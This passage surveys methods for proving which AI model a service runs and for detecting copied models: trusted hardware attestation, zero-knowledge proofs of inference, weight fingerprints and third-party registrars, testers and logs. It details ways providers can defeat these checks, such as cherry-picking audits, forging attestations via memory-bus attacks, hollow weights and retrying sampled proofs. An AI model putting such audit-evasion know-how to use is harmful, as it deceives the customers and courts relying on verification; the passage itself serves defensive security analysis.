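This prototype writes under two tokens per second, which would be far too slow for serving customers but fast enough to compare two small models once. Computing the refusal fingerprint requires a model to read about 500 prompts but not to write any answers. If each prompt had 20 tokens and the model read them no faster than it writes, one fingerprint would take an hour and a half.

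Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version using GPUs might reduce the overhead to a factor of five. Later measurements of overhead were much lower. Nvidia's H100 can extend a TEE's protection from the main processor to the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues found that this reduced throughput by 4% to 8% for a model with 7 billion weights. TEEs on Intel processors alone reduced throughput by less than 10%. For light workloads, renting a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as renting a protected Intel processor with built-in matrix hardware.

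The H100, however, doesn't encrypt its own memory or the direct links between GPUs, so a protected model that needs several GPUs has to send data between them through the main processor, which is slow. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports an overhead of under 1% on one well-configured GPU and 10% to 13% for training on eight, where encrypted traffic between GPUs accounts for the extra time.

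Poor configuration can slow the work down much more. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), calculations on a protected Blackwell GPU run at nearly full speed, but data can cross between the virtual machine and the GPU only one transfer at a time. Software that normally overlaps these transfers with other work therefore slows down until someone adapts it.

### A hash is only an identifier

A customer of an attested service can check that the hash of the loaded weights matches the hash the provider published. But as Imamura (2026) argues in *Attestable Audit*, if the weights file is secret, the customer learns only that a file with this hash is running. The customer has to trust the provider about everything else in the file.

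Imamura's remedy attaches tested properties to the hash. For ordinary software, one TEE compiles the secret source code and certifies which program it produced, using a method called attestable build. A second TEE runs published tests on the same source code and certifies the results. The customer checks that both certificates contain the same source hash, and that the compiled program's measurement matches that of the running program.

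Model weights need only the second certificate, because nobody compiles them. Imamura's example is a secret model behind an open-source server. The testing TEE receives the weights W, and the hardware signs the hash of

d = (H(W), test settings, results).

The server later hashes the weights it has loaded and includes that hash in its own attestation. If that hash equals H(W), the results apply to the model answering customers. Imamura's example of a result is a score for resistance to malicious instructions. A statement that the model doesn't match any fingerprint in a registry would fit the same format.

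These certificates are examples of confidential computing proofs, a concept that Mark Russinovich and colleagues introduced in 2024. Let x be public information, w a secret, and φ(x, w) a condition that a program can check. An open-source program in a TEE receives both x and w, checks the condition, and obtains a hardware signature on the statement

∃w. φ(x, w),

which means that some secret satisfying the condition exists. In the running case, x would contain the two hashes, the prompts and the cut-off, and w would be the two weights files. The condition would be that the files have those hashes and that their fingerprints fall below the cut-off. A cryptographic zero-knowledge proof can establish such a statement without trusted hardware, but it takes far more computation.

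Imamura's prototype tests Python scripts for security flaws inside Intel SGX. It doesn't test model weights, which would require a protected GPU.

### Showing only the favourable audits

A provider can run many audits and publish only the favorable results. If a copied model has a 5% chance of passing with any particular set of prompts, a provider that tries 20 independent sets has a 64% chance of getting at least one genuine certificate to publish.

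Imamura therefore advises relying parties to specify the test settings instead of accepting whatever certificate the provider offers. A court, for example, could set the prompts, the fingerprint method and the cut-off. A provider would then gain little by repeating the test on the same weights.

Another remedy would be to record every audit before it begins. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built a similar mechanism for AI agents that need to send a customer's data out of a TEE. Before sending anything, the program records the data, the recipient and the reason in a log that the customer can read, then waits for a second TEE, which keeps the log, to confirm the entry. In a test of agents that often use outside services, this added 0.44% to the time per task.

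An audit program could wait for the same kind of confirmation before running a test. If the provider then suppressed an unfavourable result, the log would contain an audit with no outcome. Everyone would have to read the same log, since a dishonest operator might keep two. Shiina and colleagues deal with this by fixing the log's public key in advance, so customers can check that the program and their own software use the same log.

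### What people still have to trust

A TEE removes the need to trust the operator's software and staff, but it still requires trust in other parties. The table draws on *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, and on Imamura's analysis.

| Who or what people trust | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | It could build in a backdoor, lose its root keys or issue false certificates |
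| Firmware | A flaw in the chip's built-in software could expose keys or protected data |
| Published program | The attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it works correctly |
| Compiler and other tools | A rigged compiler could insert a flaw that isn't in the source code |
| Whoever has physical custody | Somebody with the right equipment could read secrets or obtain signing keys |

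AWS supplies the protection for Nitro Enclaves and also runs the data centre, so one company fills two of these roles. The isolation also depends on Amazon's hypervisor, the software that separates virtual machines.

Physical custody became a more serious concern in 2025, when researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both use a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. TEE.fail observes encrypted data on its way to and from memory, while Battering RAM maps several memory addresses to the same physical location. Both work because the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so patterns in the ciphertext reveal information about the contents.

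The TEE.fail attack can extract the keys that sign attestations, using equipment that costs less than $1,000. If the rival in the running example hosted the machine, it could steal the developer's weights and forge a verdict that the models were unrelated, with a signature that would pass every check.

Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope for their TEEs, according to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). *AMD SEV-SNP* justifies this on the grounds that the attacks require possession of the running machine. That is reasonable for a customer who rents from a large cloud company, but it doesn't help when the host has a stake in the result. A proper fix would require new memory-encryption hardware, and *TEE Anchor* describes waiting for it as unrealistic as of 2026. This is partly because Intel has discontinued an older design that resisted these attacks, in part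 because it was slow.

Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone can extract a root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. A manufacturer can respond to such a discovery by revoking its certificates for the affected versions. Old audit certificates then fail verification too, and the audits must be rerun on repaired machines. A verdict on model identity between two companies could become invalid in the same way.

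### Where the machine stands

Imamura recommends a neutral host with no incentive to attack either side, and suggests cloud companies because they keep outsiders away from their machines. The check therefore still relies on a third party, though in a smaller role, since the host has to keep the machines physically secure but doesn't need to see the weights.

The companies also need evidence that the machine is in that building. An ordinary attestation identifies the code and the type of chip but not the location, so an operator could claim to use a reputable data centre while running the TEE in a back room. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that users of protected virtual machines implicitly trust a cloud provider that the attestation doesn't name.

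Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second signature from a separate security chip in the server, using a certificate issued by the cloud company. The TEE and this chip both record hashes of the software that starts up, and a verifier compares the two records to confirm that they come from the same machine. They built this for Intel TDX on Google's cloud, since AMD's system lacks some of the necessary records. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company would lose more from damage to its reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This assumption may not hold if the company also owns one of the disputed models.

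### Using several types of hardware

The companies could run the same check on Intel, AMD and Amazon systems to avoid depending on one chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that each party could then choose which attestation to trust. Using all three makes the verdict more reliable, because a forger would have to break every system to produce matching attestations.

The weights are less safe because each system receives a copy, so a thief has to break only one. If each of the three systems has an independent 5% chance of being secretly broken, the chance that all three are broken is one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is broken is 14%.

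The better protection against forgery also depends on running the check on all three systems and comparing the results. If a court accepted an attestation from any one system, the rival would choose a system whose attestation it could forge.

### Services available now

In September 2026, Ansari's *Beyond Training* reviewed what AWS, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered. AWS and Google rented out TEEs, but neither provided attested inference through the interfaces for their hosted models. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't document attested inference. Schnabl and colleagues' inference stage issues a certificate with each answer that ties the answer to the prompt, the weights and the TEE, but none of the four companies issued one.

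Shiina and colleagues list Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing as an existing service and say similar efforts are under way at OpenAI and Anthropic. These services are meant to hide customers' prompts from the provider, which they can do without letting customers verify which weights are running.

A third party could already build its own system from rented machines. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested models with 7 and 30 billion weights on a single protected H100, and notes that Google's cloud offers H100s with Intel TDX.

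### Signed receipts

A provider can also sign its answers without any special hardware. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a receipt that the provider attaches to each reply. It contains a hash of the customer's request and a hash of the reply, and the provider signs both. If a service sends its reply in pieces, the receipt uses a chain of hashes,

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ),

where Hᵢ is the hash of piece i together with its position. Removing, changing or reordering a piece changes the final value. A reseller that adds instructions to the request can sign a further receipt for the change, so that the customer can tell it from tampering.

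The signature shows who vouches for the answer but not which model wrote it, so a provider that substitutes a cheaper model can still issue a valid receipt for every answer. If the reply includes a model name, the provider has at least signed a false statement, which could matter in court once other evidence exposes the substitution.

Receipts would also strengthen query-only checks, because someone who invents a transcript of the rival's answers can't forge the rival's signature on them. For resold models, a receipt from the original developer would show that the reseller had forwarded the request to that developer's service.

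Guan tested AEX with a simulated model service, where checking a receipt typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. Guan also suggests combining the two methods by having a TEE issue the receipts. If the signing key never leaves the TEE and the attestation covers the loaded weights, a customer can check the attestation once and then verify only the much simpler receipt for each answer.

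## Zero-knowledge proofs about a private model

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince anyone of a fact about its secret weights while the weights stay on its own machines. The rival in the running case could prove that its model has a certain fingerprint or produced a certain answer. Unlike attestation, such a proof doesn't require anyone to trust the hardware.

### What the proof guarantees

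The company making the proof is the prover, and whoever checks it is the verifier. Completeness means an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means a dishonest prover has almost no chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

A small example has all three properties. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23, and powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps. The prover publishes the number 13 and claims to know a secret exponent w for which 2ʷ = 13. The secret is 7, since 2⁷ = 128 = 5 × 23 + 13.

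1. The prover draws a random number r = 5 and sends 2⁵, which is 9.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge k between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. The prover replies with s = r + kw = 26, which becomes 4 after subtracting 22.
4. The verifier checks that 2ˢ equals 9 × 13³. Both are 16.

An honest prover always passes, because 2^(r + kw) = 2ʳ · (2ʷ)ᵏ. A prover who doesn't know w can prepare for only one challenge, since correct replies to two different challenges would be enough to calculate w. Such a prover therefore has a one in 11 chance of passing. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits, which makes that chance negligible and stops the verifier from finding the secret by trial and error.

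The verifier learns nothing about w because it could have made up the whole exchange itself. It could pick the challenge 3 and the reply 4 first, then calculate that the opening message must be 9. The same simulator argument defines privacy for secret comparisons.

A company can't hold a live exchange with every customer, so it usually computes the challenge by hashing its own first message. Anyone can then check the proof at any time. But a cheating company can redraw r until the hash gives the challenge it has prepared for, which takes about 11 tries in the example. Designers therefore have to make the proof secure against an enormous number of attempts.

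### Three statements about committed weights

Suppose the rival has published a commitment c to its weights W. Each proof in the table shows that the rival knows weights that match c and meet one further condition. F is a fingerprint method, and W₀ is another model's weights.

| Proof | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | F(W) = f | Whether customers' answers come from W |
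| Resemblance | The similarity of F(W) and F(W₀) is s | Whether customers' answers come from W |
| Answer | The model with weights W gives answer y to prompt x | Whether W derives from somebody else's model |

Fingerprint and resemblance proofs have the same weakness as an escrow agent's verdict, because the rival can commit to a clean model and serve the copy. Only an answer proof shows that the committed weights produce the reply a customer received. A complete check therefore needs an answer proof and either a fingerprint or a resemblance proof, both for the same commitment c.

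### Weight products that survive a disguise

Zeng and colleagues specified a fingerprint proof and a resemblance proof in 2023 as part of HuRef. The fingerprint must still match if someone copies the model and rearranges its weights, so they multiply weight matrices together in a way that cancels the rearrangement.

One of these products is

M = X̂ W_Q W_Kᵀ X̂ᵀ.

W_Q and W_K are a layer's two attention tables. Each row of X̂ holds the numbers the model uses to represent one of 4,096 tokens. Zeng and colleagues choose the rarest tokens in a standard text collection because later training changes their rows least.

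A copyist can reorder the model's internal dimensions with a permutation P. It can also multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix C, provided that it adjusts W_K to compensate. The disguised copy has the tables X̂P, P⁻¹W_Q C and P⁻¹W_K C⁻ᵀ, and its product is

(X̂P)(P⁻¹W_Q C)(C⁻¹W_Kᵀ P⁻ᵀ)(PᵀX̂ᵀ) = X̂ W_Q W_Kᵀ X̂ᵀ.

Every P and C is next to its own inverse, so they all cancel. If W_Q and W_K were single numbers, for example, a copyist could change W_Q from 2 to 6 and W_K from 6 to 2 without changing their product, 12.

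HuRef uses two more products of this kind, X̂ W_V W_O X̂ᵀ and X̂ W₁ W₂ X̂ᵀ, built from other tables in the same layer. It computes all three for the last two layers, which gives six tables with about 100 million numbers in total. It measures how similar two models are by the cosine similarity between their sets of numbers.

Zeng and colleagues omit the normalisation weights from their equations, so they miss one kind of disguise, although they write that they have covered every disguise that leaves a model's design and output unchanged. Each layer of a Llama-type model has two sets of these weights, one multiplying the signals just before they reach W_Q, W_K and W_V, and the other just before W₁. Someone copying the model could reverse the sign of a random half of the weights in each set and of the matching rows in those matrices. The model would give the same answers, but all three products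 would change because they don't include the normalisation weights. Their similarity to the original should then fall close to that of an unrelated model. An examiner can prevent this by multiplying the normalisation weights into the matrices before computing the products.

### A picture instead of the products

The owner could publish the products themselves, but Zeng and colleagues publish a picture of a dog instead because, they warn, the products might reveal the model's size and the statistical distribution of its weights.

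A small neural network condenses the six tables into 512 numbers, and StyleGAN2, an image generator trained on photographs of dogs, turns those numbers into a picture. Everyone uses the same two networks, and similar tables produce similar dogs, so people can see when two models are related. Zeng and colleagues trained the first network on random matrices, so they didn't need any company's weights.

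The picture contains far less information than 100 million numbers, but it can still reveal which public model the owner started from, as a leaked fingerprint vector can. A zero-knowledge proof wouldn't prevent this, because it hides only what the prover doesn't publish.

The public also has to know that the owner computed the picture honestly. The fingerprint proof works as follows.

1. The owner draws a random number t and publishes a commitment to its weights, X̂ and t.
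2. It computes the products and the picture.
3. It proves that it knows weights, an X̂ and a t that match the commitment, that these weights and this X̂ give the products, and that the products give the published picture.

As written, these conditions don't require X̂ to come from the model. A dishonest owner could commit to the model's real weights and an invented X̂, then produce a different dog image for the same model with a valid proof. A further condition would fix this by requiring the rows of X̂ to be the committed model's rows for the prescribed tokens.

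The resemblance proof verifies the exact cosine similarity between a private model and an open one. The verifier needs the open model but learns nothing about the private one beyond the score. This doesn't quite fit the running case, where both models are private. The developer would have to give its products to the rival, or the two companies would have to compute the score jointly using a method for secret comparison.

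### Results without running proofs

Zeng and colleagues tested the fingerprint on open models from 2023. It matched all 51 derivatives to the correct base model from 18 candidates. They also showed the pictures to 72 college-educated people, who matched derivatives to bases correctly in 94.74% of cases.

Similarity scores were much higher for most related models than for unrelated ones. Among LLaMA-7B and 13 of its derivatives, the lowest score for any pair was 75.6%. The average over 28 independently trained models was 0.38%. Even four small models trained on the same data, differing only in their random initialization, scored between 2.1% and 2.4%.

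The one large exception, which Zeng and colleagues don't discuss, was a score of 46.3% for two sizes of Meta's OPT, with 6.7 and 30 billion weights, that they count as independent. At a cut-off of 20%, like the one Xu and Sheng proposed for their own fingerprint, one would have counted as a relative of the other.

These results cover only the fingerprint. Zeng and colleagues specify both proofs but report no implementation, running time or proof size for either.

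The amount of arithmetic shouldn't be an obstacle. For a model the size of LLaMA-7B, the products take about 1.9 trillion multiplications, roughly as many as the model performs to process 290 tokens. Later systems can prove calculations of that size, although the proof would also have to cover the two networks that make the picture.

### An early proof for planted marks

*ZKROWNN* (Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2023) presents a working proof for planted fingerprints, designed to let owners prove a match without using up their secret triggers. The suspect model's weights are public in this scheme, while the triggers, the expected signature and its location in the network stay secret.

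The owner proves that bits computed from the suspect network match the owner's signature. The network processes the triggers up to a chosen layer, and the program averages the activations there, multiplies the averages by a secret matrix, and turns each result into a bit. The bits match if the share that differs from the signature is below a public limit.

Sheybani and colleagues tried this on two small image-recognition networks. Making a proof took as little as 11 seconds, and checking it took as little as a millisecond. The proof for the largest example was only 128 bytes. The method requires a one-off setup for each network, which a trusted third party or the verifier runs first. Whoever runs the setup has to destroy the random numbers used in it, because they could otherwise use them to forge proofs.

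ZKROWNN has to assume that the owner follows the rules, because the triggers, matrix and signature are all secret. A dishonest accuser could run any network on any images, see which bits come out, and declare those bits to be its signature. The proof would be valid but meaningless unless the accuser had committed to all three secrets before the suspect model existed. Even then, the accuser might have chosen triggers that many independent models react to in the same way.

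The developer also can't use the scheme on the rival's model, because making the proof requires the rival's weights. The rival could make the proof instead, if it agreed to cooperate and the developer gave it the triggers.

### Proving an answer

An answer proof has to cover the whole calculation that turns a prompt into a reply. Most of that work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and a verifier can check a product without redoing it. To check a claim that Z = AB, it draws a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Zv. For example, let

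A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), Z = (19 22; 43 50), v = (2, 5).

Then Bv = (40, 54) and A(Bv) = (148, 336), which is also Zv. If someone changed the 22 to 23, Zv would begin with 153 instead of 148. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, this check needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications than computing the product. Modern proof systems build on this idea of testing a long calculation at random points, and they use commitments to hide the tables.

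The first system for large language models was zkLLM, from 2024. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured it on the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Making a proof took 388 seconds and checking it took 2.4 seconds.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November. The provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, a single H100 graphics processor can prove 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. At that rate, proving a prompt and reply totalling 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds.

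*Sable* (2026) compares these systems by the proving time for each weight and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

| System | Model | Picoseconds per weight and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 30.2 | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56, counting only the weights each token uses | Yes |
| *Sable* | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |

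Newer hardware accounts for part of the improvement over zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI* also describes a method that avoids heavy cryptography and commits to a calculation in under six milliseconds. But the method relies on weaker assumptions, and its proofs reveal some of the weights.

FlashProve is still slow compared with running the model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports a proving time of 71 to 93 times the prefill time, which is how long an optimised service needs to read a text of the same length. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a range of 70 to 95 times. At this rate, checking one disputed answer would take little computation, but proving every answer would require many times the hardware that the service itself uses.

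FlashProve could probably also prove a behavioural fingerprint if someone adapted it to release the averaged activations instead of an answer. For Xu and Sheng's refusal vector, with 500 prompts of 20 tokens each, it would need about a minute and a half on Maverick.

An answer proof still doesn't establish the quality of the committed weights. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider fills a nominally large model with weights that contribute almost nothing. The proof correctly shows that every answer comes from the committed model, but that model takes little compute to run. A HuRef proof on the same commitment might not expose this, because HuRef uses only the token table and the last two layers. The provider could keep those and fill the other layers with near-useless weights.

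### Proving random samples

Song's main objection to FlashProve is that it proves an integer version of the model, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every step. Over a long text, the two versions can produce different words, and an honest provider then can't prove the reply it sent. These failures also leak information, because they depend on hidden values inside the model. Even if only one reply in a million were unprovable, a customer could learn something by sending a million prompts.

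FlashProve-Next therefore leaves the service's own calculation unchanged and proves random samples of it.

1. The provider commits once to its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and the secret key that determines its random word choices.
2. It answers the customer normally and records intermediate values along the way.
3. After the reply is complete, it commits to this record. A hash of the commitment and the reply selects pieces of the calculation at random, with costly pieces more likely to come up.
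4. The provider proves that each selected piece gives the right result for its recorded inputs, within a margin calculated for that piece's rounding.

Like a shared random seed, the key in step 1 stops a provider from generating a reply with a cheaper model and then running the real model over the finished text.

In Song's tests on six models, no honest piece fell outside its margin once the software used the required number formats. One common default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, caused failures, so providers have to switch it off. The required formats slowed the service by 1% to 3% on a small model.

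The samples come from three pools: the work of reading the prompt, the work of writing the reply, and the choice of each word. At the default settings, the provider proves 105 samples from each, or 315 in total. If half of a pool is wrong, all 105 samples miss the errors with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰⁵. Because a hash selects the samples, a cheat can keep changing its random numbers and trying again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, so the chance that at least one succeeds is at most

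2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

or about one in 2.2 trillion. Without repeated attempts, 41 samples per pool would give the same protection. The other 64 are there only because the provider can retry.

### Errors below one half

This guarantee applies only if at least half of a pool is wrong, so nearly half of the computation can deviate without violating it. Song chose this threshold because ordinary cheating affects almost all of the computation. In tests that substituted a smaller model or used 4-bit weights, all of it counted as wrong. Lowering the threshold to 10% requires 691 samples per pool and about 6.6 times as much proving.

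Song also writes that a provider who stays just below one half would still have every reply accepted. That doesn't follow from the protocol, which rejects a proof if any sampled piece is wrong, so the chance of passing depends on how much of the pool is wrong.

| Share of one pool that is wrong | Chance of passing at the first attempt | Average number of attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% | 3 |
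| 5% | 0.5% | 220 |
| 10% | 1 in 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 13 trillion | 13 trillion |
| 49% | 2 in 10³¹ | 5 × 10³⁰ |

A new attempt needs little more than a fresh random number and a few hashes. A provider could therefore keep retrying and, within seconds, get a reply accepted with 10% of its computation wrong. At 25%, retrying until the reply passed would take far more computation than the cheating saved.

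A third party can prevent the retries. In another version of FlashProve-Next, the provider sends its commitment first, and the customer or an auditor then supplies the random number that selects the samples. With only 51 samples per pool, a reply with 10% of its computation wrong would pass about 0.5% of the time, as long as the auditor refuses to supply a second number for the same reply.

A piece of the calculation can also be correct for wrong inputs. Multiplying any table of weights by zeros gives zeros, so a provider that skips half the layers can record zeros and pass almost every test of an individual piece. Song therefore counts a piece as wrong if anything that fed into it over the previous few steps was wrong, which raised the share of pieces counted as wrong under this trick from 0.01% to 98.7%. The guarantee still does not cover a more elaborate version, which zeroes the prompt's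 signals above an early layer. Song estimates that a provider could use this version to avoid about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, with only about 4% of pieces counted as wrong. Its effect on the answers is unknown.

### Costs by model size

Sampling hasn't yet made proofs cheap.

| Model | Samples | Total proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights, consumer graphics card | 315 | 3,878 seconds | 150 megabytes | 12 seconds |
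| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights, workstation card | 153 | 570 seconds | 8 megabytes | 11 seconds |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights, workstation card | 6 | 273 seconds | 8 megabytes | 7 seconds |
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights, workstation card | One component only | 1.5 seconds | Not a proof of a reply | 0.02 seconds |

The run with 315 samples took about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply, and the run with 153 samples about 100 times as long. The run on the 4-billion-weight model shows the software can handle a larger model, but it used only six samples, too few for a useful guarantee. In the 30-billion-weight test, the weights were public and the proof wasn't tied to any answer.

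FlashProve has proved a far larger model than FlashProve-Next, with less overhead, but FlashProve-Next covers the model as the service runs it and can include hidden instructions. The faster version of FlashProve-Next lacks a complete proof of zero knowledge, which matters to a company that uses it to keep its weights secret.

Song suggests committing to every reply but proving only about 1% of them to limit the computation required. The provider must not know in advance which ones will be selected. If it uses a different model for 459 replies, the chance that at least one of them is selected is 99%.

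### What a third party still does

Every proof refers to a commitment, and somebody has to record whose commitment it is and when it appeared. Otherwise the rival could show one commitment to the court and another to its customers. It could then prove that the first belongs to a clean model and that the answers come from the second, and every proof would be valid. A registrar with a single dated list prevents this, and the dates help show which company had its model first.

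Someone other than the rival also has to fix the fingerprint method before the rival commits. For HuRef, this means choosing the tokens, the layers, the treatment of the normalisation weights and the cut-off. A rival that could choose these would look for a combination that made its copy appear unrelated, then give a valid proof of that result. With sampled proofs, the same party can supply the random numbers and decide which replies the provider must prove.

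A proof requires the cooperation of the company that holds the weights, and a guilty rival will refuse. As with attestation, a court or marketplace therefore has to require proofs for every service the rival runs.

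## Who the third party could be and what it must be trusted with

Every method of checking a model leaves some work to an outsider. In the running case, the outsider might guard the developer's secret questions for years or only draw a random number on the day of the hearing. A cloud company could draw the number but might be a poor choice to guard the questions, especially if it also sells the rival's model.

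### Kinds of trust

A third party can fail in several unrelated ways. It may leak secrets, for example if an employee sells the test questions to the rival. It may compute the wrong result because of a bug or a bribe. It may have gone out of business by the time the developer discovers the copy. It may treat the two sides unequally without breaking any written rule, for example by letting only the developer repeat a failed test. It may also collude, which matters most in designs that divide a secret between several bodies.

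An honest third party can still be incompetent. It might apply a cut-off designed for one kind of fingerprint to another, and routinely accuse innocent companies as a result. Cryptography does little to prevent this, since a zero-knowledge proof can show that a score is above the cut-off but not that the cut-off is sensible. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) notes that outside assessment can reduce conflicts of interest, but that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want.

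Xu and Sheng concede that their escrow agent would be a "single point of failure". The other designs give the third party less to hold, but each still depends on it in some way.

| Design | What the third party sees | What it could fake | What happens if someone breaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint escrow | Both fingerprints, and the suspect's weights if it computes the fingerprint itself | The score or the verdict | Outsiders can identify a model's public ancestor or forge a relative; any stored weights leak |
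| Registrar | Commitments and their dates | An earlier date, or the absence of an entry | Few secrets leak, but an intruder could backdate a claim |
| Secret questioner | Questions, expected answers and the suspect's replies | The transcript or the number of matches | The provider can block every unused question |
| Reference holder | Reference answers; for recomputation, also the weights, system prompts and conversations | The reference, so that an honest service fails or a substitute passes | Little is lost for an open model; a closed model's weights may leak |
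| Attested hardware | The host sees encrypted files and their sizes | Nothing while the hardware holds; any verdict once it has the signing keys | A physical attack could expose both companies' weights |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Commitments and proofs | Dates, random numbers and, in some systems, the secret setup | The weights stay safe, but a provider that learns the random choices early can cheat around them |

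A breach of the secret questioner does the most lasting damage, because the developer can plant new questions in its next model but not in the copy that the rival already has.

### Separate registrar, tester and judge

The simplest way to limit a third party's power is to divide its work among several bodies. Xiong and colleagues already separate the authority that issues keys from the judge who queries the service. A fuller division would have three parts.

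1. A registrar records the date of the developer's commitment. The developer keeps the questions itself, so the registrar never sees them.
2. When a dispute begins, the developer gives the questions to a tester. The tester checks them against the commitment, queries the rival's service, and reports the number of matches.
3. A judge, who set the threshold beforehand, hears objections and gives the verdict. The judge reads the transcript only if one side challenges it.

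No single body can now invent a date, a transcript and a verdict together, and nobody outside the developer's company holds the questions before the dispute. But the developer has to pay three organisations, and it loses its evidence if it loses its only copy of the questions.

The tester can still falsify the transcript or warn the rival. To make this harder, the judge could forward the tester's questions to the rival's service and two control services, and return the replies under code names, so a corrupt tester wouldn't know which replies to alter. This creates a new risk because the judge would also have the questions, but that risk is smaller than the one it replaces.

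### Dividing a stored secret

Some designs need a body, such as an escrow agent, to hold secrets for a long time. Secret sharing can divide such a secret among several bodies. The comparison protocol described earlier needed both shares, but Adi Shamir's 1979 method lets the owner choose how many shares are enough to recover the secret.

Suppose the developer wants any two of three bodies to be able to recover the number 9, the first entry of its toy fingerprint. All calculations keep the remainder after division by 23. The developer draws a random slope, say 5, and computes points on the line

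y = 9 + 5x.

The bodies receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 14, 19 and 1 (24 minus 23). Two points determine a line, so any two bodies can find its value at x = 0, which is the secret. The first two, for example, compute 2 × 14 − 19 = 9. A body that knows only the value 14 learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret exactly one slope gives 14 at x = 1.

The owner would split each number of a real fingerprint into shares separately, using a larger modulus, so each body's shares would together take about as much space as the fingerprint itself. The bodies don't have to reassemble the fingerprint in a dispute, because a protocol for secret comparison can work on the shares.

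The number of shares required affects both secrecy and availability. Suppose each body has a 10% chance of leaking its share and, separately, a 10% chance of having closed by the time the developer needs it.

| Arrangement | Chance that the secret leaks | Chance that nobody can recover it |
|---|---|---|
| One body holds it | 10% | 10% |
| Three bodies each hold a full copy | 27% | 0.1% |
| Three shares, any two are enough | 2.8% | 2.8% |
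| Three shares, all are necessary | 0.1% | 27% |

These figures assume that the bodies fail independently. If all three store their shares with the same cloud company, one breach there may expose every share. Two of the bodies could also collude without leaving a trace, since they could recover the secret without the third.

A thief might steal one share this year and another next year. The bodies can guard against this by refreshing the shares. They jointly choose a random line through zero, such as y = 4x, and add its values to their shares, which turns 14, 19 and 1 into 18, 4 and 13. The secret is still 9, but a stolen 14 is useless with the new 4, because 2 × 14 − 4 gives 1 after subtracting 23, instead of 9. The bodies have to delete their old shares for this to work.

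A dishonest body can also submit a false share. If the second body reports 20 instead of 19, the three possible pairs give secrets of 8, 9 and 12. Everyone can see that a share is false but not who lied. The developer should therefore publish a commitment to each share when it makes the deposit.

Sharing works less well for test questions, because somebody has to read a question to ask it. If the questions are encrypted in batches, the owner could share only the keys among the three bodies, so that two of them have to agree before a tester can open a batch.

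### A public record of verdicts

A third party that works in private can withdraw an awkward verdict, or give one answer to a court and another to a customer. Recording its verdicts in an append-only log makes both visible. Certificate Transparency, a system for recording website certificates, has used such logs since 2013.

The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For four verdicts a, b, c and d, the root is

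H( H(H(a) ‖ H(b)) ‖ H(H(c) ‖ H(d)) ).

To show that c is in the log, the operator supplies H(d) and the combined hash of a and b. Anyone can then recompute the root. In a log of a million verdicts, this evidence is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A similar calculation shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

Independent witnesses can stop the operator from keeping two logs. They compare the roots they receive and sign only a root that extends the last one they signed.

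As with attested audits, the third party should make a log entry when it opens a case, recording the method and the cut-off, and another when it finishes. The log would also show how many services the third party has tested for the same developer, which a court needs in order to calculate the chance of a false alarm.

Publicizing an investigation can harm an innocent company because customers may leave when they learn of it. The third party could log only a cryptographic commitment to the company's name until the case ends. A log also preserves any false verdicts along with the true ones.

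### Appeals

A losing party could ask a second tester to repeat the check. How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the results. The earlier test, with 20 questions and a threshold of three matches, has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 and detects 79% of copies in the worked example.

If a finding of copying requires both testers to agree, the false-alarm rate falls to one in a million, but the tests detect only 62% of copies. If a third tester breaks ties, they detect 89% and raise a false alarm about once in 333,000 cases. This requires up to three sets of secret questions.

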